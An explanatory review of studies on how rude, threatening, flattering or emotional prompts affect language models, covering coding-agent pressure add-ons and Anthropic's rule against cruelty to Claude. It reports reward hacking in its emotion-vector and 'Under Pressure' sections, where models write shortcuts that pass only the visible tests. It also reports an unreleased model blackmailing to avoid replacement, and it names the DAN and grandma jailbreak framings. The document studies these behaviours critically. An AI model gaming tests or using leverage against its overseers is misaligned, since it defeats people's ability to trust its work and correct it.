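### Rude prompts and fifty questions

Two months after the Wharton test, a much smaller study seemed to contradict it. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) of Pennsylvania State University reported that GPT-4o answered more accurately when prompts were rude. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, then put each question in five tones, none of which included a threat. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "Hey gofer, figure this out."

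GPT-4o averaged 80.8% over ten runs with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones, a difference of two questions on the 50-question test. The score differences easily passed the paper's significance tests because the scores barely changed from run to run, but repeating the same 50 questions can only show that a difference is stable for those questions. A score of 82% on 50 questions has a standard error of about five points as an estimate of how GPT-4o would do on other questions of the same kind. Deep Research had also supplied the answers used for marking, so if it made a mistake, a correct reply could have been marked wrong.

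Dobariya and Kumar called their experiments preliminary and suspected that more advanced models might ignore tone. In February 2026 they ran the 50 questions again, and that May they reported the results in a longer paper, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026). The table shows GPT-4o's percentage of correct answers in both runs.

| Tone | 2025 study | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 |
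| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 |

Accuracy no longer rises steadily as prompts go from polite to rude. Very rude prompts still score highest, but only 0.4 points above very polite ones, and neutral prompts have dropped from the middle to last place. The researchers attributed most of the remaining variation to noise, though the differences between neutral prompts and the two extremes were still statistically significant. Two of the other models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano, answered nearly every question correctly in every tone, which suggests the questions were too easy to show much about how tone affects them.

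Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite tendency in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, which tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Neutral or very polite prompts did better than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, mostly by small margins. Very rude prompts did better in only five.

### Threats on 570 questions

The more useful part of the May 2026 paper is a larger test that included actual threats. Dobariya and Kumar took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark with questions from elementary to professional level. They added two tones, flattery and threats. One threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The neutral version had no opening sentence. The table compares the percentage of correct answers.

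| Model | Neutral | Threatening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 71.2 |

Brin had said that all models tend to do better, but in this test only one of the four did, by 1.3 points. The other three did worse, by up to 11 points. All four differences were statistically significant. The model that improved and one of those that got worse were both from Google and had nearly the same name.

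Some of the threats were also insults (one called the model the worst of all scumbags), so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the threat. But very rude prompts without a threat lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5-nano by only about four points each, less than the threatening prompts did.

To explain the pattern, Dobariya and Kumar proposed that tone triggers different modes of processing. A threat might make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, while GPT-5-nano might classify it as a possible attempt to get round its rules and divert effort to checking for violations. They acknowledged that this was speculative. Outsiders can't check it because the companies don't reveal enough about their models, and an explanation with a separate mode for each outcome can fit almost any results.

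### Reasoning, length and cost

A third paper from the same pair, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (July 2026), makes the threat results look fragile. Kumar and Dobariya tested the same four models on the same 570 MMLU questions, but this time they told the models to write out their reasoning step by step before choosing an answer. They also counted output tokens, the word fragments for which companies bill customers.

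| Model | Neutral, % correct | Threat, % correct | Neutral, tokens | Threat, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 88.7 | 270 | 261 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.2 | 87.0 | 1,222 | 1,605 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 88.6 | 800 | 942 |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.4 | 86.9 | 1,216 | 1,234 |

GPT-5-nano's 11-point loss became a gain of half a point. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that the earlier threats had helped, now did worse when threatened, and GPT-4o's result also changed direction. The researchers had changed several other things between the studies, including the wording of the threats and the neutral prompt, and had switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning. Switching it off could explain the Gemini 2.5 Flash result if, as they suggested, a threat had made the model reason for longer. The earlier effects may equally have come from particular sentences rather than from threats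 in general.

The change of method between the May and July studies affected scores more than tone did. With a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored about 17 points higher in July than in May, and no tone in either study raised any model's score by nearly as much.

The paper's headline result was that output length varied by up to 44.3% with tone. The largest difference was on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which used an average of 2,195 tokens after a polite prompt and 1,222 after a neutral one. In an email quoted in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, a November 2026 Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Kumar said that rude and threatening language produces shorter responses while polite and sycophantic language produces longer ones. But on three of the four models, threats produced longer answers than neutral wording did.

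Another problem is that the prompts differed in more than tone. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", and the very rude one asked for an answer without "useless commentary". The polite one asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. Even the neutral one asked for a single letter. Kumar and Dobariya had matched the prompts for length, but they gave different instructions about how much to write, and a model that follows instructions should respond to those in any tone.

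*Does being rude to AI work?* (Bennett, 2026) compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models. Bennett works for Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems. Much of the apparent saving from rudeness disappeared once he separated tone from requests for brevity, and users who want shorter, cheaper answers can make those requests without being rude.

Shorter responses can skip reasoning that a question needs. Kumar and Dobariya looked at the 25 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got right with the neutral prompt and wrong with the rude one. In about 20 of them, the model settled on a plausible wrong option, often after a shortcut in its reasoning. On a physics problem about a moving truck, it used 435 tokens after the rude prompt, applied a standard formula and got the answer wrong. After the neutral prompt, it used 10,358 tokens, worked through the calculus and got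 the answer right. Overall, the model got only 17 more questions right with the neutral prompt, so there must have been about eight that it got right only with the rude one.

### Choosing an emotion for each question

Two studies from April 2026 returned to the emotional wording that EmotionPrompt had made popular, instead of threats and payments. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" They added these before questions from six benchmarks and tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

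The effects were smallest in arithmetic and medicine. On grade-school mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 95.0% without emotion in the prompt and between 94.6% and 95.4% with it. The results varied most on SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's intentions and reactions, where a model is more likely to mistake a feeling in the prompt for part of the problem, but no emotion helped consistently there either. Changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

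Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy more than any emotional sentence added to it. In the surprise condition, paraphrasing the mathematics problems lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy from 95.0% to 87.2%.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt, which the Wharton group had failed to do. Their system, EmotionRL, first tries all six emotions on each question in a training set and records a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It gives emotion k a weight of exp(r_k − m) divided by the sum of exp(r_j − m) over all six emotions, where m is the average reward for that question. If three emotions led to the right answer, each of those gets a weight of about 0.24 and each of the others about 0.09. If all six succeed or all six fail, the weights are equal. A small neural network learns to predict these weights from the meaning of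 the question. For a new question, the network picks one emotion, and the language model answers once.

On the five benchmarks where the researchers could train it, EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions. The gains were modest, and that average is easy to beat when some of the emotions reduce accuracy. The system also requires a large set of similar questions with known answers, which someone typing a threat into a chatbot doesn't have. The gains may have nothing to do with emotion, since models react so much to trivial changes in wording that a network choosing among six neutral sentences might do equally well. The study didn't test this.

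The other April study is weaker. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested only GPT-4o mini, with prompts that added joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity. The largest change in accuracy was from 91% to 93%, with human-written encouragement. But the score without added emotion ranged from 89% to 93% across the study's comparisons, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They also reported that positive wording made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to praise or agree. The scores for human-written encouragement don't show this consistently, and GPT-4o mini both helped write the prompts and judged the answers.

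### Newer models

Most of these models were small or already ageing when the researchers tested them, and by November 2026 most users no longer had access to GPT-4o. A search found no tests of how tips or threats affect the accuracy of the strongest models of late 2026 (GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4).

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study from that November, does show how an incentive can backfire. It examined how Claude, Gemini and GPT models label facts about people mentioned in a text. If the text doesn't give someone's occupation, the correct label is "cannot determine", but a model that recognises the name may fill in the occupation from memory. This happened 17.0% of the time with ordinary instructions. Offering money for a definite answer raised the rate to 29.3%, and threatening to remove the annotator for low accuracy raised it to 25.7%. The remembered occupations were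 nearly always true, so a demand for accuracy encouraged the models to supply them, even though the task was to label only what the text supported. A plain reminder about namesakes reduced the rate to zero.

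## Pressure on coding agents and a rule against cruelty, 2026

In 2026 many programmers were handing work to coding agents, language models that write, run and correct software over many steps, and they complained that the agents sometimes stopped too early. The accuracy tests at Wharton and Penn State didn't measure this, because a model has little opportunity to give up on a multiple-choice question. A threat that doesn't make a model more accurate on physics questions might still keep an agent working.

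### The PUA add-on

The best-known attempt to make agents work harder is *pua*, an add-on that a developer using the name tanweai published on the code-sharing site GitHub. PUA stands for "pick-up artist", which in Chinese internet slang came to mean emotional manipulation at work, according to *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026). WUJI counted more than 13,000 stars for the project. Users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, so the count measures interest rather than effectiveness.

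The add-on is a set of instructions that an agent loads alongside its task. Its author lists five "lazy patterns" that the add-on is meant to correct, such as running the same command three times and declaring the problem unsolvable, or suggesting that the user handle the matter manually. The instructions take effect after two failures in a row, when the agent is about to say it can't continue, or when the user types something like "try harder". The scolding, written in the language of a corporate performance review, gets harsher with each failure.

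| Failure | What the agent is told | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | "Trust is simple — don't disappoint." | Carry on as normal |
| 2nd | "The agent next door solved this in one try." | Switch to a fundamentally different approach |
| 3rd | "What's your underlying logic? Where's the leverage?" | Search, read the source code, form three hypotheses |
| 4th | "3.25. This is meant to motivate you." | Complete a seven-point checklist |
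| 5th and later | "Other models can solve this. You're about to graduate." | Enter "desperation mode" |

The add-on's grading scheme gives 3.25 for passive work and 3.75 for taking initiative. The English version borrows its phrases from performance improvement plans, the formal warnings that some Western companies give to struggling employees.

Without the middle column, most of this table is sound, ordinary debugging advice, such as trying another approach after two failures and reading the source code before guessing again. The author advertises the rhetoric as making the agent "afraid to give up" and the debugging method as giving it "the ability not to give up". The add-on includes both, so an improvement could come from either.

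The author's showcase example has the same problem. An agent trying to find out why a server wouldn't load kept changing the protocol format and guessing version numbers. The user then triggered the add-on, which made the agent work through the seven-point checklist. It read the error messages word by word, found a folder of logs it had never opened, and used them to trace the fault. The author says the checklist was part of the turning point, but a calm instruction to read the logs might have worked just as well.

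The author also reports a benchmark of nine bug scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 ran each scenario once with the add-on and once without it, and passed every time. With the add-on it made 36% more fixes, checked its work 65% more often and used its tools 50% more. The benefits were clearest in two review tasks. In a check of configuration files, the agent found all six problems with the add-on and four without it, and the two it missed were security risks. In the other task, it found nine problems with the add-on and six without it.

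Those extra finds would be useful, but the author credits the first of them to a "proactive initiative checklist". With only one run in each condition, it is also impossible to distinguish the add-on's effect from ordinary variation between runs. The figures don't support the headline promise to double productivity. The nine runs with the add-on took 663 seconds in total, against 472 without it, which is 40% more time for the same pass rate.

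The add-on includes two alternative modes that a better experiment could use. One replaces most of the scolding with encouragement, and the other imitates a nagging Chinese mother. The author describes both as having the "same rules" as the original. Running all three modes many times on the same bugs, along with a version that has the rules but no emotional language, would show whether the scolding contributes anything.

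### Trust or fear

In March 2026, WUJI compared fear with kindness in prompts, using NoPUA, a trust-based rival to PUA. WUJI created NoPUA, chose the test scenarios and decided what counted as a discovery. The paper discloses this, but it is still a good reason for caution, especially since no second person checked the scoring.

NoPUA tells the agent that the user trusts its ability and judgment. It also gives the agent a five-step debugging method inspired by the *Dao De Jing*, the classic Daoist text. The scenarios came from real bugs in one software project of about 3,000 lines. In six of them, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4, had to fix a specific fault, and in three it had to review code for problems. The main measure was the number of "hidden" problems, meaning faults that the task description hadn't mentioned.

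In a first study, with one run per scenario, the agent found 51 hidden problems with NoPUA and 32 without it. The same table lists the total number of problems found, including hidden ones, as 33 with NoPUA and 39 without it. These figures are inconsistent, because a total of 33 can't include 51 hidden problems.

The second study is more useful because it repeated the runs and added a fear condition. The agent went through all nine scenarios five times under each of three conditions, for 135 sessions in total. The table shows averages per run of nine scenarios.

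| Condition | Investigation steps | Hidden problems found |
|---|---|---|
| No added framing | 27.6 | 38.6 |
| Trust (NoPUA) | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Fear | 30.8 | 42.4 |

NoPUA raised the number of hidden problems the agent found by 25%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.016). Fear raised it by 10%, which wasn't significant, and WUJI concluded that fear is "motivationally inert" for AI agents.

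That conclusion is much too strong. WUJI compared trust with the baseline using a Mann–Whitney test, but used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for fear. With only five pairs of runs, the lowest two-sided p-value a signed-rank test can produce is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the comparison for fear couldn't have reached the usual 0.05 threshold even if fear had outperformed the baseline in all five pairs.

The paper's averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of fear from about 6 fewer hidden problems to about 14 more. The gain under trust, 9.6, is well inside that range. When WUJI compared trust and fear directly on hidden problems, the difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.249), although the agent took significantly more steps under trust. The results are therefore compatible with fear being useless, mildly harmful or about as good as trust.

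The conditions also differed in more than tone. The fear condition was a short text in PUA's style, with lines such as "Passive = fired", but without the checklists in the actual add-on. NoPUA included a whole debugging method. WUJI writes that "structure produces rigor", which is the most plausible explanation for these results and for PUA's own benchmark results. If that is right, the prompts may need neither the expressions of trust nor the threats.

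### Emotion vectors

Both of these projects borrow from human psychology, which raises the question of whether anything inside a model corresponds to the fear or desperation they talk about. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied this question in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) by examining the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

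When a model reads or writes text, its artificial neurons become active to different degrees, and researchers can record that activity as a long list of numbers. The team listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". They asked the model to write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity. An emotion's vector is the pattern of activity characteristic of its stories.

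A vector found this way might respond only to emotional vocabulary. To check, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. Only the dose varied. As it rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector less active. The prompts contained no frightening words, so the vectors were responding to the situation described.

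This is the closest thing so far to a mechanism for the stakes prompt. It also fits the older idea that models pick up emotional patterns from human writing, since Anthropic found that the vectors came largely from the first stage of training, on text. But a change in a model's internal activity doesn't necessarily improve its answer.

The researchers tested what the vectors do by steering the model. They added a vector to the model's activity while it worked to strengthen that pattern, or subtracted it to weaken the pattern. They tried this on programming tasks whose requirements the model couldn't honestly meet. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other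 lists. Passing a test without doing the real task is called reward hacking.

The "desperate" vector started low on such tasks, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. That timing could be a coincidence, but the steering experiments gave stronger evidence that the vectors affect behavior. Turning "desperate" up increased reward hacking, and turning "calm" up reduced it.

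The model cheated more when the researchers turned "calm" down, and its text filled with outbursts in capitals. Cheating rose just as much when they turned "desperate" up, but the model's prose was sometimes composed and methodical, so a programmer reading it might see nothing wrong.

In a separate test, an early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an affair it could use for blackmail. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering toward "desperate" again raised the rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering toward "anger" also increased blackmail, but at high levels the model told the entire company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

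These experiments show that patterns linked to emotion concepts can drive a model's behaviour. They don't show that folk threats work, because the researchers changed the model's activity directly and Anthropic's account includes no test of threat prompts. It is unknown from this study whether a line about kicking puppies moves the "desperate" vector, or how far. If a threat did raise it, the model would cheat more on these tasks rather than write better code. This matters for an add-on like PUA, which raises the pressure after every failure, when the "desperate" vector was already rising in Anthropic's tests. PUA's own benchmark couldn't have revealed the problem, since the agent could solve every scenario honestly.

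Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and says they don't tell us whether the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects even to this cautious label. Emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the paper finds that Claude's patterns change its output without doing all three. This objection to the name doesn't affect the steering results.

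### Feedback on impossible tasks

In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) came closer to testing the folk version by changing the prompt's wording instead of the model's internal activity. The main experiment gave a very small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, four programming tasks that are impossible under the stated rules, such as finding the largest number in a list without looking through it.

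The model first attempted the task and then received feedback in one of eight emotional framings. It did each task five times per framing, for 20 conversations per framing and 160 in all. Usman counted the final replies that contained words used to admit difficulty, such as "impossible", and those that contained words associated with shortcuts. The last column of the table counts programs that passed all the tests the model could see but failed some hidden ones, which is a more direct sign of cheating.

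| Framing | What the feedback told the model | Honest words | Shortcut words | Passed only visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | The constraint can't be met honestly | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity | The task is impossible; explain why | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement | Honesty is the right move | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shame | Others solved similar problems easily | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | Senior leaders are watching | 0 | 0 | 1 |
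| Threat | The project may be cut; only visible tests count for now | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Urgency | The system is down; make it work on the visible inputs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pressure | A shortcut is acceptable | 0 | 11 | 3 |

The "pressure" message included the statement that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", so a model that took a shortcut after reading it was following instructions. The result therefore does not prove that pressure makes models cheat. Shortcut words appeared only under the three framings that pointed the model towards the visible tests. There were none under the framings based on shame or being watched by senior leaders, which applied emotional pressure without that hint.

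The calm framing had the opposite advantage, because it told the model that the task couldn't be done. The word counts made this problem worse by including phrases from the prompts. "Cannot" and "general case" counted as honest and appeared in the calm message, while "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut" counted as signs of hacking and appeared in the pressure message. A small model that only echoed its instructions would have produced much of the pattern. On the more direct measure, chance could easily explain the difference between three cases out of 20 and none.

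Usman sensibly interprets the results to mean that explicit permission to aim for the visible tests was a stronger trigger than stress in general. He also tried steering on four multiple-choice prompts. In a larger Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, adding the "pressure" pattern raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 52% to 59%, in line with Anthropic's results. In the smaller model, it lowered the probability from 16% to 12%, while adding the "calm" pattern raised it to 27%. Results from Claude may therefore not carry over to other models, though four prompts are far too few to be sure.

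### Swearing after a failure

Companies hold enormous records of real conversations, but these are an unreliable guide to whether swearing at a chatbot helps get a problem fixed. People mostly swear after something has gone wrong, so angry messages cluster around hard problems, which are less likely to get fixed whatever the user writes.

Suppose 1,000 people complain about a faulty answer. The model fixes the problem 90% of the time for the 800 people whose problem is easy and 40% of the time for the 200 whose problem is hard. Swearing has no effect on either rate, but 5% of the people with easy problems swear and half of those with hard ones do. Of the 140 people who swear, 76 (54%) get a fix, compared with 724 (84%) of the 860 who stay polite. Swearing appears to lower the chance of a fix by 30 percentage points, but only because people with hard problems swear more often.

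More data wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same gap. Comparing problems of similar difficulty would help somewhat, if researchers could measure difficulty well enough. The reliable way is to run an experiment that continues the same failed conversation once with an angry complaint and once with a calm one containing the same information, and to repeat this many times.

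The same bias affects PUA. The add-on activates after repeated failures, so a log of its use would mostly contain tasks that were already going badly. This might make the add-on look harmful even if it helped.

### Anthropic's rule against cruelty

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced new rules in its *2026 Usage Policy update*, including one on abusive behaviour towards its models. The rule took effect on November 12, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

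CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying that its ban covers only "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026), Anthropic exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and testing and research.

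An ordinary threat prompt therefore almost certainly doesn't break the rule. Someone who writes "get this right or I'll shut you down" does it once and wants a better answer, so the behaviour is neither sustained nor purposeless. PUA is a slightly harder case because it can scold an agent for hours, but its users also have an obvious purpose. The experiments described here would count as research.

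A different part of the policy applies to threats meant to overcome a refusal. It forbids bypassing a model's safeguards without Anthropic's permission, and lists jailbreaking as an example. A user who tried the DAN points game or the grandma framing on Claude to get forbidden material would break that rule, however kindly they phrased it.

*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that Claude enforces the cruelty rule mainly by ending the conversation. Goa notes that Anthropic gave two of its models this ability in August 2025, as a last resort after repeated refusals and attempts to redirect the user. The rule doesn't mention bans, but Anthropic reserves the right to suspend or close accounts for any violation of its policy.

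Anthropic adopted the rule as a precaution. According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026), a summary on the technology site Slashdot, the company accepts that there is no evidence Claude can suffer, but argues that uncertainty about AI consciousness justifies some care. If there is even a modest chance that a model can suffer, and the rule deprives users of nothing they have a good reason to want, the rule is worth having.

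Critics reply that this treats software as a person. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported a backlash on those grounds, along with a debate about how much control users should have. Goa names Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV among those who have publicly denied that AI could be conscious. If they are right, the rule doesn't protect anyone, and it may encourage people to see feelings where there are none.

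The disagreement is about how seriously to take the possibility that language models are conscious, which nobody can yet measure. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 estimated its own chance of being conscious at 15–20%, and that the researcher Kyle Fish gave a figure of 15% in 2025. The model's estimate is poor evidence, because a model trained on human writing about consciousness can produce such a number whether or not it has any experiences.
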